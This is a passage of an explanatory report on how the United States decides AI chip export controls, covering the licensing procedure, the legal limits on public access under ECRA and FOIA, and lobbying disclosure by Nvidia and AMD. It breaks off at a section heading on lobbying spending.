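# Transparency and independent review of US export control decisions on AI chips

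## How does the United States control AI chip exports, and who decides?

Export controls are rules that forbid sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without the government's permission. Since October 2022, the United States has applied them to the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI), mainly to keep those chips out of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a small agency inside the Commerce Department, writes the rules, grants or refuses licenses and pursues violators. The Defense, State and Energy departments also review license applications, and the president can overrule them all. The government publishes some of these decisions in the Federal Register, its daily record of rules and notices, but shares much of what it decides only with the company that made the request.

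### Why chips, and which ones

BIS regulates "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. AI chips are an obvious example because the same processor can help diagnose a patient or model a nuclear explosion. BIS has reported that China could use such chips to modernize its military, develop nuclear weapons and conduct espionage, according to *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The aim of the controls also grew. For years the United States had tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in key technologies, but in September 2022 the national security adviser announced that it would now seek the largest lead it could get.

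The first chip rule followed on October 7, 2022. It required a license to export chips above certain performance thresholds to China, and it restricted the equipment for making advanced chips. It also covered certain foreign-made chips produced with American technology, software or manufacturing equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications for China under a "presumption of denial", which meant it would refuse a license unless the exporter persuaded it otherwise. Two more rules, released on October 17, 2023, revised the first. One of them, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), replaced the 2022 definition of a controlled chip with a simpler one.

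That definition sits in entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, the government's catalogue of controlled goods. BIS reprinted the entry in February 2025, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Its main measure is "total processing performance", or TPP:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

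The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations. A chip that can do 300 trillion multiply-and-adds a second on 8-bit numbers scores 2 × 300 × 8 = 4,800, and so does one that can do 150 trillion on 16-bit numbers. A chip falls into the upper tier of control if it scores at least 4,800, or if it scores at least 1,600 and has a "performance density" (roughly, TPP per square millimeter of silicon) of at least 5.92. The density rule covers small chips that a buyer could use in larger numbers. A lower tier covers weaker or less dense chips and requires licenses for fewer destinations. Chips for gaming and other uses outside data centers are exempt from both tiers if they score below 4,800.

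Under the export rules as written in February 2025, an upper-tier chip needed a license for any destination in the world. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had introduced this worldwide requirement, but Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule. From then on, the written rules differed from the policy Commerce applied.

### The law and the agency

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018 formally gives the power to control exports to the president, who must rely on the secretary of commerce and other officials to exercise it. In consultation with the secretaries of state, defense and energy, the secretary of commerce maintains a list of controlled items and another of foreign parties who threaten national security, requires licenses and sets their conditions. The secretary must also keep the public "appropriately apprised" of changes in policy, regulations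 and procedures, a standard that leaves the secretary a lot of discretion. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets out its detailed rules under the act in the Export Administration Regulations, which are public.

BIS does all this with a few hundred people. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) reports that the bureau's funded positions rose from 403 in fiscal 2013 to 585 in fiscal 2024. More than half of the new posts went to an office that vets foreign technology in American supply chains, which is a separate job. Export Administration, the unit that handles licenses, went from 217 positions to 218, while the applications it processed each year rose 53 percent, from 24,782 in 2013 to 37,943 in 2023.

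The Bureau of Industry and Security had lost 101 employees, or 19 percent of its head count, since 2024, Bloomberg News reported in April 2026 (republished by Transport Topics as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*). They included at least 15 licensing officers, according to anonymous sources. A person familiar with the agency's operations told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled workers who did not want to change how they did their jobs.

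The administration has asked Congress for more staff, mostly investigators. In testimony on July 14, 2026, the under secretary who runs BIS asked to increase enforcement positions from 299 to 669 and enforcement officials overseas from 25 to 65 (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). The licensing side would gain 38 engineers and technical experts, mainly to support enforcement cases. The full request comes to 1,077 positions, according to *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

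### The forms a decision can take

A published rule changes the regulations for everyone and comes with an explanation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It also lists what exporters must certify and caps a company's shipments to China and Macau at half of what it ships to American customers. The rule does not show who has since received a license under the policy. It took effect the day it was published because ECRA exempts such rules from the usual requirement to invite public comment first.

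An interim final rule is also binding immediately, but BIS collects comments afterward and may revise it. All three chip rules of 2022 and 2023 were interim final rules, which BIS justified partly by citing the risk that buyers would stockpile. BIS answered some of the comments on the 2022 rule a year later, and some of those on the 2023 rules in April 2024.

ECRA lets BIS use a private "is informed" letter to tell a person "individually by specific notice" that an export now needs a license. BIS can therefore impose a requirement on one company that would otherwise take a rule. A letter also needs fewer approvals. At the July 2026 hearing, Kessler told House members that for these letters "we don't necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process" as for a license (S&P Global, 2026). The question came up because a June letter had restricted two AI models made by Anthropic. Gregory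 Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that major policy increasingly arrives in private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply equally to all. Kessler responded that the June letter was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 lists the restriction of Nvidia's H20 chip among the year's achievements, but does not include it in the list of the year's regulatory changes.

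The Entity List names foreign companies and people to whom exporters may not send specified goods without a license. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury decides on additions. It votes within 30 days of receiving a proposal unless its members unanimously agree to wait, and an agency that disagrees with the result can appeal as far as the president, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations. BIS publishes the additions but not the proposals that fail or stall, so the public depends on leaks to learn about those. In a July 29, 2026 letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, cited a Reuters report that BIS had held off listing more than 100 companies flagged as security risks. She also noted that BIS had made no additions since October 9, 2025. BIS,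 in its own account, stresses the 142 entities it added in 2025, and Kessler told the July hearing that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

BIS issues guidance to explain how it interprets its existing rules. Guidance is less binding than a rule, but a careful company will treat it as a warning. On May 13, 2025, BIS issued three guidance documents on advanced chips.

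The last form is a decision not to enforce, and the main example is the end of the AI Diffusion Rule. The annual report's list of regulatory changes gives a Federal Register citation for nearly every entry that alters a rule, but for this one it gives the words "press release".

### One application, step by step

Suppose an American company wants to sell data-center chips to a buyer in China. It applies through the online system of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describing the chips, the parties and the intended use. *Part 750*, the BIS regulations on license processing, requires officials to resolve the case or refer it to the president within 90 calendar days of the application's registration. President Clinton set that limit and most of the procedure that still applies in Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls* (1995).

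The time limit for reviewing a license application can pause while the applicant answers questions, during a delay the applicant has agreed to, while American officials check the buyer's reliability, and while the State Department seeks assurances from a foreign government. No public docket lists the application.

In the first 9 days, BIS checks that the company has classified the chip correctly and asks for anything missing. It can then approve the application, tell the company that it intends to deny it, return it because the export needs no license, or refer it to the other departments, and none of these steps becomes public. Defense, State and Energy have the right to see any application, though each may tell BIS that it does not want to review certain kinds.

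Within the next 30 days, each reviewing department recommends approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must give reasons and cite both the statute and the regulation behind them. If a department misses the deadline, the regulations treat it as having no objection. These recommendations stay inside the government.

Reviewers do not always see all the relevant documents, which BIS keeps in several systems, some of them classified. Officials at the other departments told GAO that they have sometimes recommended denial just to trigger a dispute, because everyone then gets the additional information. A recorded disagreement therefore may not mean that anyone opposed the sale.

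If the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, made up of officials from the same four departments. Military and intelligence representatives attend but do not vote. The chair, a Commerce civil servant, hears the others and then decides alone, within 14 days of the deadline for recommendations. A few categories, such as commercial communications satellites, go to a majority vote instead. The applicant may present information in person at an open session but does not hear the officials deliberate.

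Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the committee from 2015 to June 2021, described its work in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee*. Kim said that a single neutral chair keeps the first ruling close to the written rules and away from politics, and that no one department can dominate. Kim also rejected the charge that the chair routinely ignored the Defense Department. Kim's own decisions were at issue in that charge, and outsiders have no published record to check the defense against.

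A department that objects to the Operating Committee chair's decision has 5 days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy. The appeal must be in writing and signed by a Senate-confirmed official or someone properly acting as one. The committee consists of officials at the assistant-secretary level and is chaired by the assistant secretary of commerce for export administration. It decides by majority vote within 11 days. A tie leaves the Operating Committee chair's decision in place, according to Kim. With four departments voting, overturning that decision therefore takes three votes, and if Commerce backs its own chair, all three other departments must vote against it.

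The head of a dissenting department has another 5 days to appeal to the cabinet-level Export Administration Review Board. The secretary of commerce chairs the board, and the secretaries of state, defense and energy are its other voting members. It too decides by majority within 11 days. The secretary of commerce may also call a meeting on a case without an appeal.

*The president.* The head of a department that loses at the board has 5 days to write to the president. The order sets no deadline for the president's answer. The periods before that answer (9, 30, 14, 5, 11, 5, 11 and 5 days) add up to 90 days.

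Kim estimated that only about 1 percent of applications traditionally reached the Operating Committee, that 5 to 10 percent of its decisions went on to the Advisory Committee, and that cases rarely reached the board. At the 2025 volume of about 30,500 applications, those rates would mean about 300 cases a year at the Operating Committee and 15 to 30 at the Advisory Committee. Chip cases may well be escalated more often than average, since Kim also described a surge of disputes over Huawei and other Chinese companies after 2019, but the government publishes no count that would show whether they are. In July 2026 Warren asked BIS whether the two committees were still meeting regularly and requested an answer by August 12.

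An approved applicant receives a numbered license, often with conditions, and BIS can revoke it without notice. Before denying an application, BIS must send the applicant a letter stating the legal basis for denial and what changes might lead to approval. The letter must also give the specific considerations behind the decision, but only as far as national security and foreign policy allow. The company has 20 days to respond, and the denial becomes final on the 45th day unless BIS tells the company that the decision has changed. The company then has another 45 days to appeal within Commerce. Kim wrote that in escalated cases, the company learns the decision but not which department raised which concern.

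BIS's annual report gives an average processing time for all license applications, but not for AI chips alone. BIS told Congress that applications took 62 days on average in 2025, within the 90-day limit and close to the 2024 average of 60 days, despite a 43-day government shutdown. The average in 2023 was 38 days. Chip companies describe much longer waits. In *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, an early 2026 survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, 56 percent of respondents put their average wait above 180 days. Only 31 firms gave substantive answers, about two-thirds of them in semiconductors, and unhappy firms had more reason to reply. Both figures can be right, because BIS's average also covers firearms, fracking equipment and everything else the agency licenses. A separate average for AI chips would show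 how far apart they really are.

### Outside the process

The 1995 order sets out a procedure for resolving disagreements between departments, but it is much less useful when an application is left undecided. In that case no department has lost a vote, so there is nothing to appeal, and the order expressly gives applicants no right to enforce its deadlines.

That gap has become important because political appointees are now reportedly more involved in individual cases. According to the Bloomberg story in Transport Topics, Kessler has insisted since 2025 on being able to review and veto nearly every license, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick often demands the final say. The regulations give the under secretary a defined role only in appeals. The person familiar with BIS's operations called the account of Lutnick's involvement false and said that tighter control had not caused a backlog.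 A White House spokesman described the agency's approach as "nimble and hands-on" and contrasted it with earlier rubber-stamping. Several firms in the CSIS survey reported that applications for China seemed to wait at the final stage for guidance from BIS's leadership. Neither source is conclusive, because both rely on anonymous insiders or companies, but they describe the same bottleneck at a point where the written procedure doesn't provide for a decision.

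The White House also takes part directly. Its budget office reviewed the three chip rules of 2022 and 2023 and circulated them to other departments, and its National Security Council supplied information in January 2022 that helped start the first one. The president can also announce a decision before the formal process begins. According to a client note on JD Supra, a site where law firms publish, President Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that the government would allow H200 sales to China in return for a 25 percent fee, and BIS issued the rule to implement the policy on January 15. This is consistent with the chain of command, because ECRA gives the power to the president. But when this happens, the four-department review starts after the main question has been decided, and the licensing file has no record of the advice behind the decision.

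| Decision | Who normally takes part | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Final rule | BIS, other departments, White House budget office | Full text and explanation |
| Interim final rule | The same | Full text, then comments once the rule is in force |
| Individual license | BIS, Defense, State, Energy | Yearly totals and an average processing time |
| "Is informed" letter | BIS; no sign-off from other departments required | Nothing, unless the company or an official discloses it |
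| Entity List addition | Committee of four or five departments | Names of those added; nothing on stalled or rejected proposals |
| Guidance | BIS | Full text |
| Decision not to enforce | Commerce leadership | A press release, if Commerce issues one |

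## What may the government keep secret about these decisions?

Most of the secrecy around chip exports is lawful because the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) allows it. One section exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from most of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on how federal agencies make and explain their decisions. Another makes license information confidential. Anyone can still request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), but the confidentiality section limits what they can get.

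### The exemption from ordinary procedure

Under section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency that wants to make a rule must normally publish a proposal, invite public comment and issue the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. The agency must usually wait 30 days before the rule takes effect, and anyone may petition it to change or repeal a rule. Under other sections, an agency that refuses a company's written application must usually give brief reasons, and before it revokes a company's license it must usually warn the company and give it a chance to comply.

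The APA also lets people sue the agency. Judges in those suits expect a reasoned explanation showing that the agency weighed the important evidence and answered the main objections. This is a large part of why ordinary federal rules have such long introductions.

ECRA, at 50 U.S.C. § 4821(a), exempts export control functions from sections 551, 553 through 559 and 701 through 706 of the APA, which together cover rulemaking, hearings, licenses and lawsuits. The exceptions concern civil penalties, where a company that BIS wants to fine still has a right to a formal hearing.

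How much the public loses depends on the kind of decision, and for published rules the loss is moderate. The APA has its own exceptions for military and foreign affairs and for cases where an agency has good cause to skip comment. BIS could therefore probably have issued some of its chip rules quickly anyway, though it would have had to defend that choice in court. BIS also explains its rules voluntarily and often takes comments once they are in force. In November 2026 the Commerce Department again used an interim final rule, this time to close a loophole in the chip controls (Dille, 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*). But the APA does not require BIS to collect comments on such a rule or answer them.

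Even if the APA applied to individual license decisions, it would make little public. It requires an agency to explain a refusal only to the applicant, and BIS already sends applicants a letter with its grounds before a denial. The APA forbids private contacts between interested parties and decision makers only in formal, trial-like proceedings, so a chief executive's private talk with the commerce secretary about a license would probably not violate it.

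Section 4821(c) still requires the president to notify the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee before amending the Export Administration Regulations, and to explain the proposed amendment's "intent and rationale". The section sets no minimum notice period and does not require anyone to publish the explanation. The duty covers only amendments, so it does not apply when officials issue a license or a private "is informed" letter. Arguably, it also did not apply to the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, since the rule's text remained in the regulations.

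Congress included sections 551 and 553 in the list of exempted sections but left out section 552, which is FOIA, so FOIA still applies to BIS.

### What counts as confidential

Section 4820(h) of the same title of the U.S. Code begins with a limited form of openness: the government may withhold information it obtains under ECRA only as far as a statute permits. It then sets apart a large category that officials must withhold. This covers information that someone submits, or the government obtains, in connection with license applications, reporting requirements, enforcement or "other operations" under the act. Congress gave five examples:

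- license applications and the licenses themselves
- requests for a product classification or an advisory opinion, and the government's responses
- license determinations and "information pertaining thereto"
- information or evidence from any investigation
- information connected with international agreements

The government may keep secret much more than licensing decisions. For example, when a company asks BIS whether its new chip falls below the control threshold, neither its competitors nor the public can see the answer, even though it may determine whether the chip needs a license.

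The secretary of commerce can lift this confidentiality by determining that release is "in the national interest". The section sets no criteria for that judgment and gives the exporter no veto. A secretary could use it to publish the buyer and quantity in every license for Nvidia's H200 chip, or to publish only a favorable total. Congress has separate rights to the information. Representative Brian Mast used them on November 19, 2026 to publish details of Nvidia's and AMD's license applications for China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

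### How the FOIA exemptions work

Under FOIA, an agency must release a requested record unless it can prove that one of nine exemptions applies. Even then, it must release any part that it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. Exemptions 1, 3, 4 and 5 matter most for chip export decisions.

Exemption 1 protects properly classified information, such as an intelligence report on who really controls a foreign buyer.

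Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from someone else. Chip prices, order sizes and customer names could all qualify. The agency has to show that the information is confidential, which can be hard. In *Government Accountability Project v. U.S. Department of Treasury*, a whistleblower group sought records about a Treasury license that allowed an American company, Delta Crescent, to deal in Syrian oil despite sanctions. The judge refused to rule for either side because they still disagreed about whether the withheld information was confidential. Treasury's sanctions licenses do not fall under ECRA, so the case gives an idea of the argument BIS would face over each chip license if it had only Exemption 4 to rely on.

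Exemption 5 protects internal government communications that a court would not normally make the government hand over in a lawsuit. Agencies use it mostly for the drafts, advice and recommendations that officials exchange before a decision, such as the Defense Department's recommendation on a chip license. It usually does not cover purely factual material or final decisions. It also usually does not cover a company's letters to an agency, because the Supreme Court held in 2001 that the exemption excludes communications from outsiders pressing their own interests.

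Since 2016, an agency has also had to show for most exemptions that release would foreseeably cause harm. That requirement does not apply to Exemption 3, which covers records that another statute keeps secret. According to a Department of Justice guide to FOIA, the other statute must leave officials no discretion, set particular criteria for withholding, or refer to particular types of matters. A statute passed after the OPEN FOIA Act of 2009 must also cite the paragraph of FOIA that contains Exemption 3, and ECRA, which dates from 2018, does. Exemption 3 is the most useful exemption for BIS because BIS can withhold records covered by section 4820(h) without showing that release would cause harm.

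### Three rulings under the older law

Before ECRA, the confidentiality rule for licenses came from the Export Administration Act, which Congress always passed as a temporary law. The 1969 version protected "information obtained" under the act. In 1978 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, found that wording too broad for Exemption 3. Congress replaced it in 1979 with section 12(c), which protected only information obtained to consider license applications, or concerning them. Requesters then challenged section 12(c) in three appeals courts and lost each time.

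In 1985 Richard Lessner requested a list of the American companies and people licensed to export to the Soviet Union, without prices or quantities. The Ninth Circuit upheld Commerce's refusal in *Richard Lessner v. United States Department of Commerce* (1987). The judges accepted section 12(c) as an Exemption 3 statute because Congress had meant it to be one, it left Commerce little discretion, and it covered a narrow class of material. They reasoned that license holders are successful applicants, so a rule that protects applicants' names also protects theirs.

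The government told the court that Congress had wanted to protect exporters from harassment by people who disliked their products or customers. The judges found little support for this in the congressional debates. They thought Congress was more likely worried about competitors, who could combine an exporter's name with other public information to work out its commercial position. Exemption 4 might have protected the same names, but only case by case, and Congress had preferred a "bright-line rule".

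The Ninth Circuit also recounted that the House came close to requiring more disclosure. Representative Dan Quayle proposed keeping licensing information secret for six months after the government issued a license. The government would then have had to disclose the type of goods, their destination, end use and quantity, while the names of the parties, the value and the price stayed confidential. The House instead chose an amendment that kept more information secret. Under Quayle's version, the public could have learned how many AI chips BIS had approved for a country and for what purpose, but not which company was buying them.

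The next two cases depended on a lapse in the Export Administration Act, which expired in August 1994 and which Congress did not renew until November 2000. In the meantime, President Clinton kept export controls in place by executive order, using emergency powers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Exemption 3 requires a statute, and the confidentiality statute had lapsed during those six years.

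Two Florida newspaper publishers used that argument to seek the names of everyone licensed to export to Cuba from 1996 to 1999, along with the goods and services involved. They won in the trial court, but the Eleventh Circuit reversed. In *Times Publishing Company v. United States Department of Commerce* (2001), Judge Hull reasoned that Congress had written the confidentiality rule, renewed it every time it renewed the act, and given the president the power to fill the gaps between renewals. Hull called it "truly nonsensical" to protect applications filed before August 1994, release those from the next six years, and then protect new ones again.

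In July 1999 the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group, made a much larger request, for records of every license application since 1995 for dual-use exports to China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia. It also asked which departments had reviewed each application and what each department had recommended. Commerce supplied only totals, and the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 in its favor. In *Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control v. United States Department of Commerce*, Judge Rogers (2003) wrote that the test under Exemption 3 was whether Congress itself had recognized the danger of releasing such data. Rogers found that more than fifty years of legislation showed it had, and considered the group's argument that the exemption required a statute still in force too formalistic.

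Judge Randolph dissented, mockingly summarizing the majority's position as "The statute has expired but its legislative history is good law". He agreed that section 12(c) would have justified the secrecy if it had still been law. But he argued that it had expired, that an executive order is not a statute, and that the emergency powers act did not even mention the Export Administration Act, so the majority could rely only on what Congress had once intended. The dissent is more persuasive on the wording of Exemption 3, and the majority's reading depends heavily on committee reports and floor speeches.

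### Whether those rulings still hold

Randolph's objection no longer helps anyone who wants chip records, because ECRA has no expiry date and its confidentiality rule cannot lapse as the old one did. A July 2026 Department of Justice list of statutes that courts have accepted under Exemption 3 includes section 4820(h)(1) and cites all three older cases in support. The Department of Commerce's *Exemption 3 Statutes* still lists the 1979 act. A request for the names of companies with H200 licenses would almost certainly fail today for the reasons given in *Lessner*.

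The case for secrecy is weaker for the material that ECRA added. The Ninth Circuit accepted the old rule partly because it was narrow, and noted that the rule did not cover other kinds of export data. ECRA's reference to information from "other operations" is close to the 1969 wording that the D.C. Circuit rejected. A requester could argue that these words are too vague for Exemption 3. BIS could answer that ECRA lists five types of material and cites the exemption by its section number, and that the 1969 law did neither.

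The law firm Husch Blackwell has already tested how far the new rule extends. It represented Yangtze Memory Technologies, a Chinese chipmaker on the Entity List, and wanted the final proposals that led officials to list the company and its Japanese subsidiary. The firm filed its requests on September 27, 2023 and sued a year later, according to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2024).

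According to the trade journal WorldECR (2025), Judge John Bates ruled in October 2025 that BIS had not adequately justified its use of either Exemption 1 or ECRA, and that merely reciting the damage from releasing classified information was not enough. BIS then gave the court a fuller explanation, and on April 7, 2026 Bates ruled in its favor on both grounds, according to a summary by FOIA Advisor, a website that tracks such cases. He accepted that the proposals could reveal what American intelligence could collect and whom it was watching, as well as the methods and priorities of export enforcement.

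This was a trial court's ruling, which other judges are free to reject, but it extends secrecy under ECRA beyond license applications to the reasons for putting a company on a public list. The case also shows what a FOIA lawsuit can achieve against BIS, since the firm forced the agency to explain its secrecy in more detail but got none of the disputed proposals.

### The American Oversight requests

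American Oversight, a watchdog group that regularly sues for government records, began a much broader test on December 3, 2026, when it sent FOIA requests to six federal offices that set and enforce AI chip policy. It announced them in *Watchdog Launches Investigation into Nvidia’s Influence Inside the Trump Administration* (2026). The requests seek communications, text messages and calendar entries since January 20, 2025 between senior officials and six Nvidia executives, according to the group's *Uncovering Nvidia’s Influence on the Trump Administration* (2026). The officials include Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

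The group chose well in requesting exchanges with Nvidia rather than officials' internal discussions, because this avoids much of Exemption 5. But the requests will not cover the internal emails that might show whether Nvidia's arguments changed anyone's mind. Based on the law, the likely results are roughly as follows, though each office will make its own decisions.

| Record | Likely result | Main reason |
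|---|---|---|
| Date, time and participants of a meeting | Released | Meeting an outside company is not internal deliberation |
| Subject line of a calendar entry | Often released, but blacked out if it identifies a license or an investigation | Section 4820(h) |
| Briefing paper attached to a calendar entry | Mostly withheld | Exemption 5 |
| Nvidia's general arguments about a rule | Released in part | Exemption 4 may cover sales figures and product plans |
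| Messages about a particular license | Withheld | Section 4820(h) |
| Messages about an open investigation | Withheld | Section 4820(h) and FOIA's law enforcement exemption |

Calendars are therefore the best prospect, although FOIA doesn't cover all of them. The D.C. Circuit held in 2006 that it covers an official's calendar if colleagues use it for agency business, but not if the official keeps it essentially for personal convenience. Even a calendar that is released may show little more than "meeting" and a time if it leaves out invitees, notes and attachments. In an earlier request for Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's calendar, American Oversight specified a format that would include all three.

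Emails will probably cause the hardest disputes, since a single message can mix lobbying with licensing. Suppose an Nvidia executive writes to Lutnick that the H20 chip is harmless, that the rule against it is a mistake and that BIS should approve a pending application. Section 4820(h) clearly protects the part about the application. Commerce may claim that the section protects the whole message as information submitted "in connection with" an application. American Oversight would reply that the general argument can be separated from the rest and that Congress meant to protect exporters from competitors, not to hide lobbying. The old cases don't settle this, because those requesters wanted data about licenses, not correspondence about policy.

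Enforcement raises a similar problem. American Oversight cites a *New York Times* report that Nvidia's general counsel emailed Commerce agents in August 2025 about their investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, and that the agents declined to meet. If the email exists, it is the kind of contact the group wants to document, but it is also information from an investigation, which ECRA expressly protects from disclosure.

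FOIA does not apply to the president or the president's closest staff. If President Trump had a private call with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, an agency would have nothing to release unless one of its officials joined the call or received an account of it.

An agency can release text messages only if it still has them. FOIA does not require officials to keep records for future requests, but other federal laws require them to preserve official records. In a letter dated November 11, 2026, which the Senate Banking Committee published, lawmakers asked Commerce, the State Department and the White House to preserve all records about exports of Nvidia's advanced chips to China, and to confirm by November 17 that they had given the necessary orders. If the offices complied, the messages that existed in mid-November should still be there for American Oversight's requests.

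Under FOIA, an agency has 20 business days to decide what it will release and which exemptions it will claim (letter from the House Oversight Democrats, 2025). Counting from December 3, that period ends in early January 2027. The agency can take 10 more business days in unusual circumstances, and it may hand over the records after it announces its decision. If it misses the deadline, the requester can go to court.

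Past cases suggest a much longer wait. In another American Oversight case, from 2025, the State Department was still searching for records in March 2026 and had not said when it would first release any, according to the parties' *Joint Status Report* (2026). In April 2026 American Oversight (2026) sued again, after agencies failed to produce records about the influence of Palantir, a data company. The group has also spent a year and a half seeking a Justice Department memo about a jet that Qatar gave the United States, and the department now wants to withhold all of it, as American Oversight told its readers on December 4.

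If the group sues over the Nvidia requests, the first calendar pages could arrive during 2027. Disputed emails will take longer. Husch Blackwell asked for a few specific documents and waited two and a half years for the trial court's final ruling. At the same pace, a ruling on the disputed Nvidia emails would come in mid-2029, after the current presidential term ends.

### Advisory committees and White House logs

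Records of BIS's technical advisory committees might let the public see who advised the government on chip rules without filing a FOIA request. Industry specialists serve on these committees with officials, and the committee closest to AI chips deals with information systems. The Federal Advisory Committee Act, which ECRA leaves in force, requires BIS to announce the meetings in the Federal Register and hold them in public unless it has legal grounds to close them.

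BIS has usually announced an open session of its advisory committee followed by a closed one. Its notices have cited the need to protect trade secrets and to avoid a premature disclosure that would frustrate a planned agency action. Both grounds make sense when the committee discusses, for example, a new performance threshold, since buyers might rush to order chips before it takes effect. But outsiders also miss the part of the meeting in which a chip company's engineer might argue for a higher threshold. The committee must keep minutes of closed sessions, and anyone may request them under FOIA, subject to the usual exemptions. The Federal Advisory Committee Act's requirements don't apply when an executive meets the secretary alone, because the act covers only groups that give collective advice.

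The White House must disclose some lobbying over export rules for AI chips. Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, requires agencies to send significant draft rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office. The order excludes most rules on military and foreign affairs but expressly covers those on exports of non-defense goods, which include commercial AI chips. While the office reviews a draft, it must keep a public log of its contacts with outsiders, and it posts the date and participants of each meeting online. If Nvidia met the office about a chip rule under review, the meeting should appear in the log.

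The log omits most other ways to influence a chip decision. It does not cover meetings with only Commerce officials, or anything that happens before the draft reaches the budget office. It also omits lobbying over licenses, because the office reviews rules, not individual applications. If a company had lobbied President Trump directly for the H200 policy, which he announced before BIS issued the rule, the order would not have required anyone to log the conversation. A requester could not count on getting White House visitor records either, because the D.C. Circuit held in 2013 that FOIA does not cover records of visits to the president's own office.

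## How do companies lobby on chip rules, and what must they disclose?

Agencies release little about their contacts with chip companies, but the companies must disclose some of their lobbying. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires them to report every quarter how much they spent, which subjects they lobbied on and which parts of the government their lobbyists contacted. They do not have to report what anyone said, and most chief executives never appear in the reports. Separate ethics laws require officials to disclose their investments and, except for the president, to stay out of some decisions that affect those investments.

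### Who must register and what they report

Under the act, a lobbyist is someone who lobbies for pay, makes more than one lobbying contact for a client, and spends at least 20 percent of their working time for that client on lobbying over a three-month period. Research and preparation count toward the 20 percent. A company with its own lobbyists must register once it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter, and an outside firm must register for any client who pays it more than $3,500.

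Chief executives are missing from the lobbying reports largely because of the 20 percent test. Nvidia's Jensen Huang could visit the White House several times in a quarter and still spend far less than 20 percent of his time on lobbying.

A lobbying contact is a message to a covered official meant to influence a law, rule, policy or license. Covered officials include the president, White House staff, members of Congress and their aides, and political appointees in the departments, but very few career civil servants. A company's lawyer could therefore call a licensing officer at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repeatedly without making a lobbying contact.

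The act's definition of a lobbying contact excludes messages to an agency about a law enforcement investigation it is handling or a filing it must by law keep confidential. Because the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) makes license applications confidential, a company could argue that a call to the commerce secretary about its pending license is not a lobbying contact. A call to the president about the same license would be harder to exempt, since the White House does not process the application.

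Lobbying reports are due 20 days after each quarter ends. They contain an estimate of total lobbying costs, the specific subjects under each broad issue area, the agencies and houses of Congress that the lobbyists contacted, and the lobbyists' names and former government jobs. The form has no field for the date of a meeting, the official's name or the official's reply. A company also does not have to disclose whether it supports or opposes a bill.

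### One filing from an eventful quarter

Between July and September 2025, the Trump administration reversed its restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip and announced that the government would take 15 percent of the revenue from sales to China. Nvidia's filing for those months in the U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2025), signed on October 20, contains very little about either decision. Under trade issues, it lists the Chip Security Act (a bill that would require chipmakers to help track exported chips), the annual defense bill, the implementation of the Export Control Reform Act and amendments to the export regulations. It names five lobbyists, who contacted both houses of Congress, the Commerce and Treasury departments, the National Security Council and two other White House offices.

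The filing does not mention the H20, China or any license. It also omits Huang and President Trump, although Trump had spoken publicly about their meetings. At a press conference on August 11, a reporter asked about Huang's hope of selling China a weaker version of Nvidia's next-generation chip, the B300. "I think he's coming to see me again about that," Trump replied, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). Nvidia did not have to list such a meeting if Huang did not meet the definition of a lobbyist, because a company reports only the agencies that its lobbyists contacted.

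Nvidia's next *Lobbying Report* (2026) covered the fourth quarter, when Trump made his H200 announcement, but it repeated the previous filing's description of trade issues nearly word for word.

AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in AI chips, gave even less detail in its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for January through March 2026. One entry consists of "Export control rule changes (no specific legislation)." AMD listed twelve government bodies beneath it, including BIS but also the FBI and the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It probably copied the list, since the same twelve appear under its other heading, so a reader can't tell which of them AMD lobbied about export controls.

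A company's private position can also differ from what an outsider would guess. Nvidia listed the Chip Security Act in each of these filings, and the chip industry opposed the bill. But according to a summary by the news site Newsroom America, *MIT Technology Review* reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster, who backed the bill, that the bill's tracking requirements were technically feasible.

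### What Nvidia and its trade association spend

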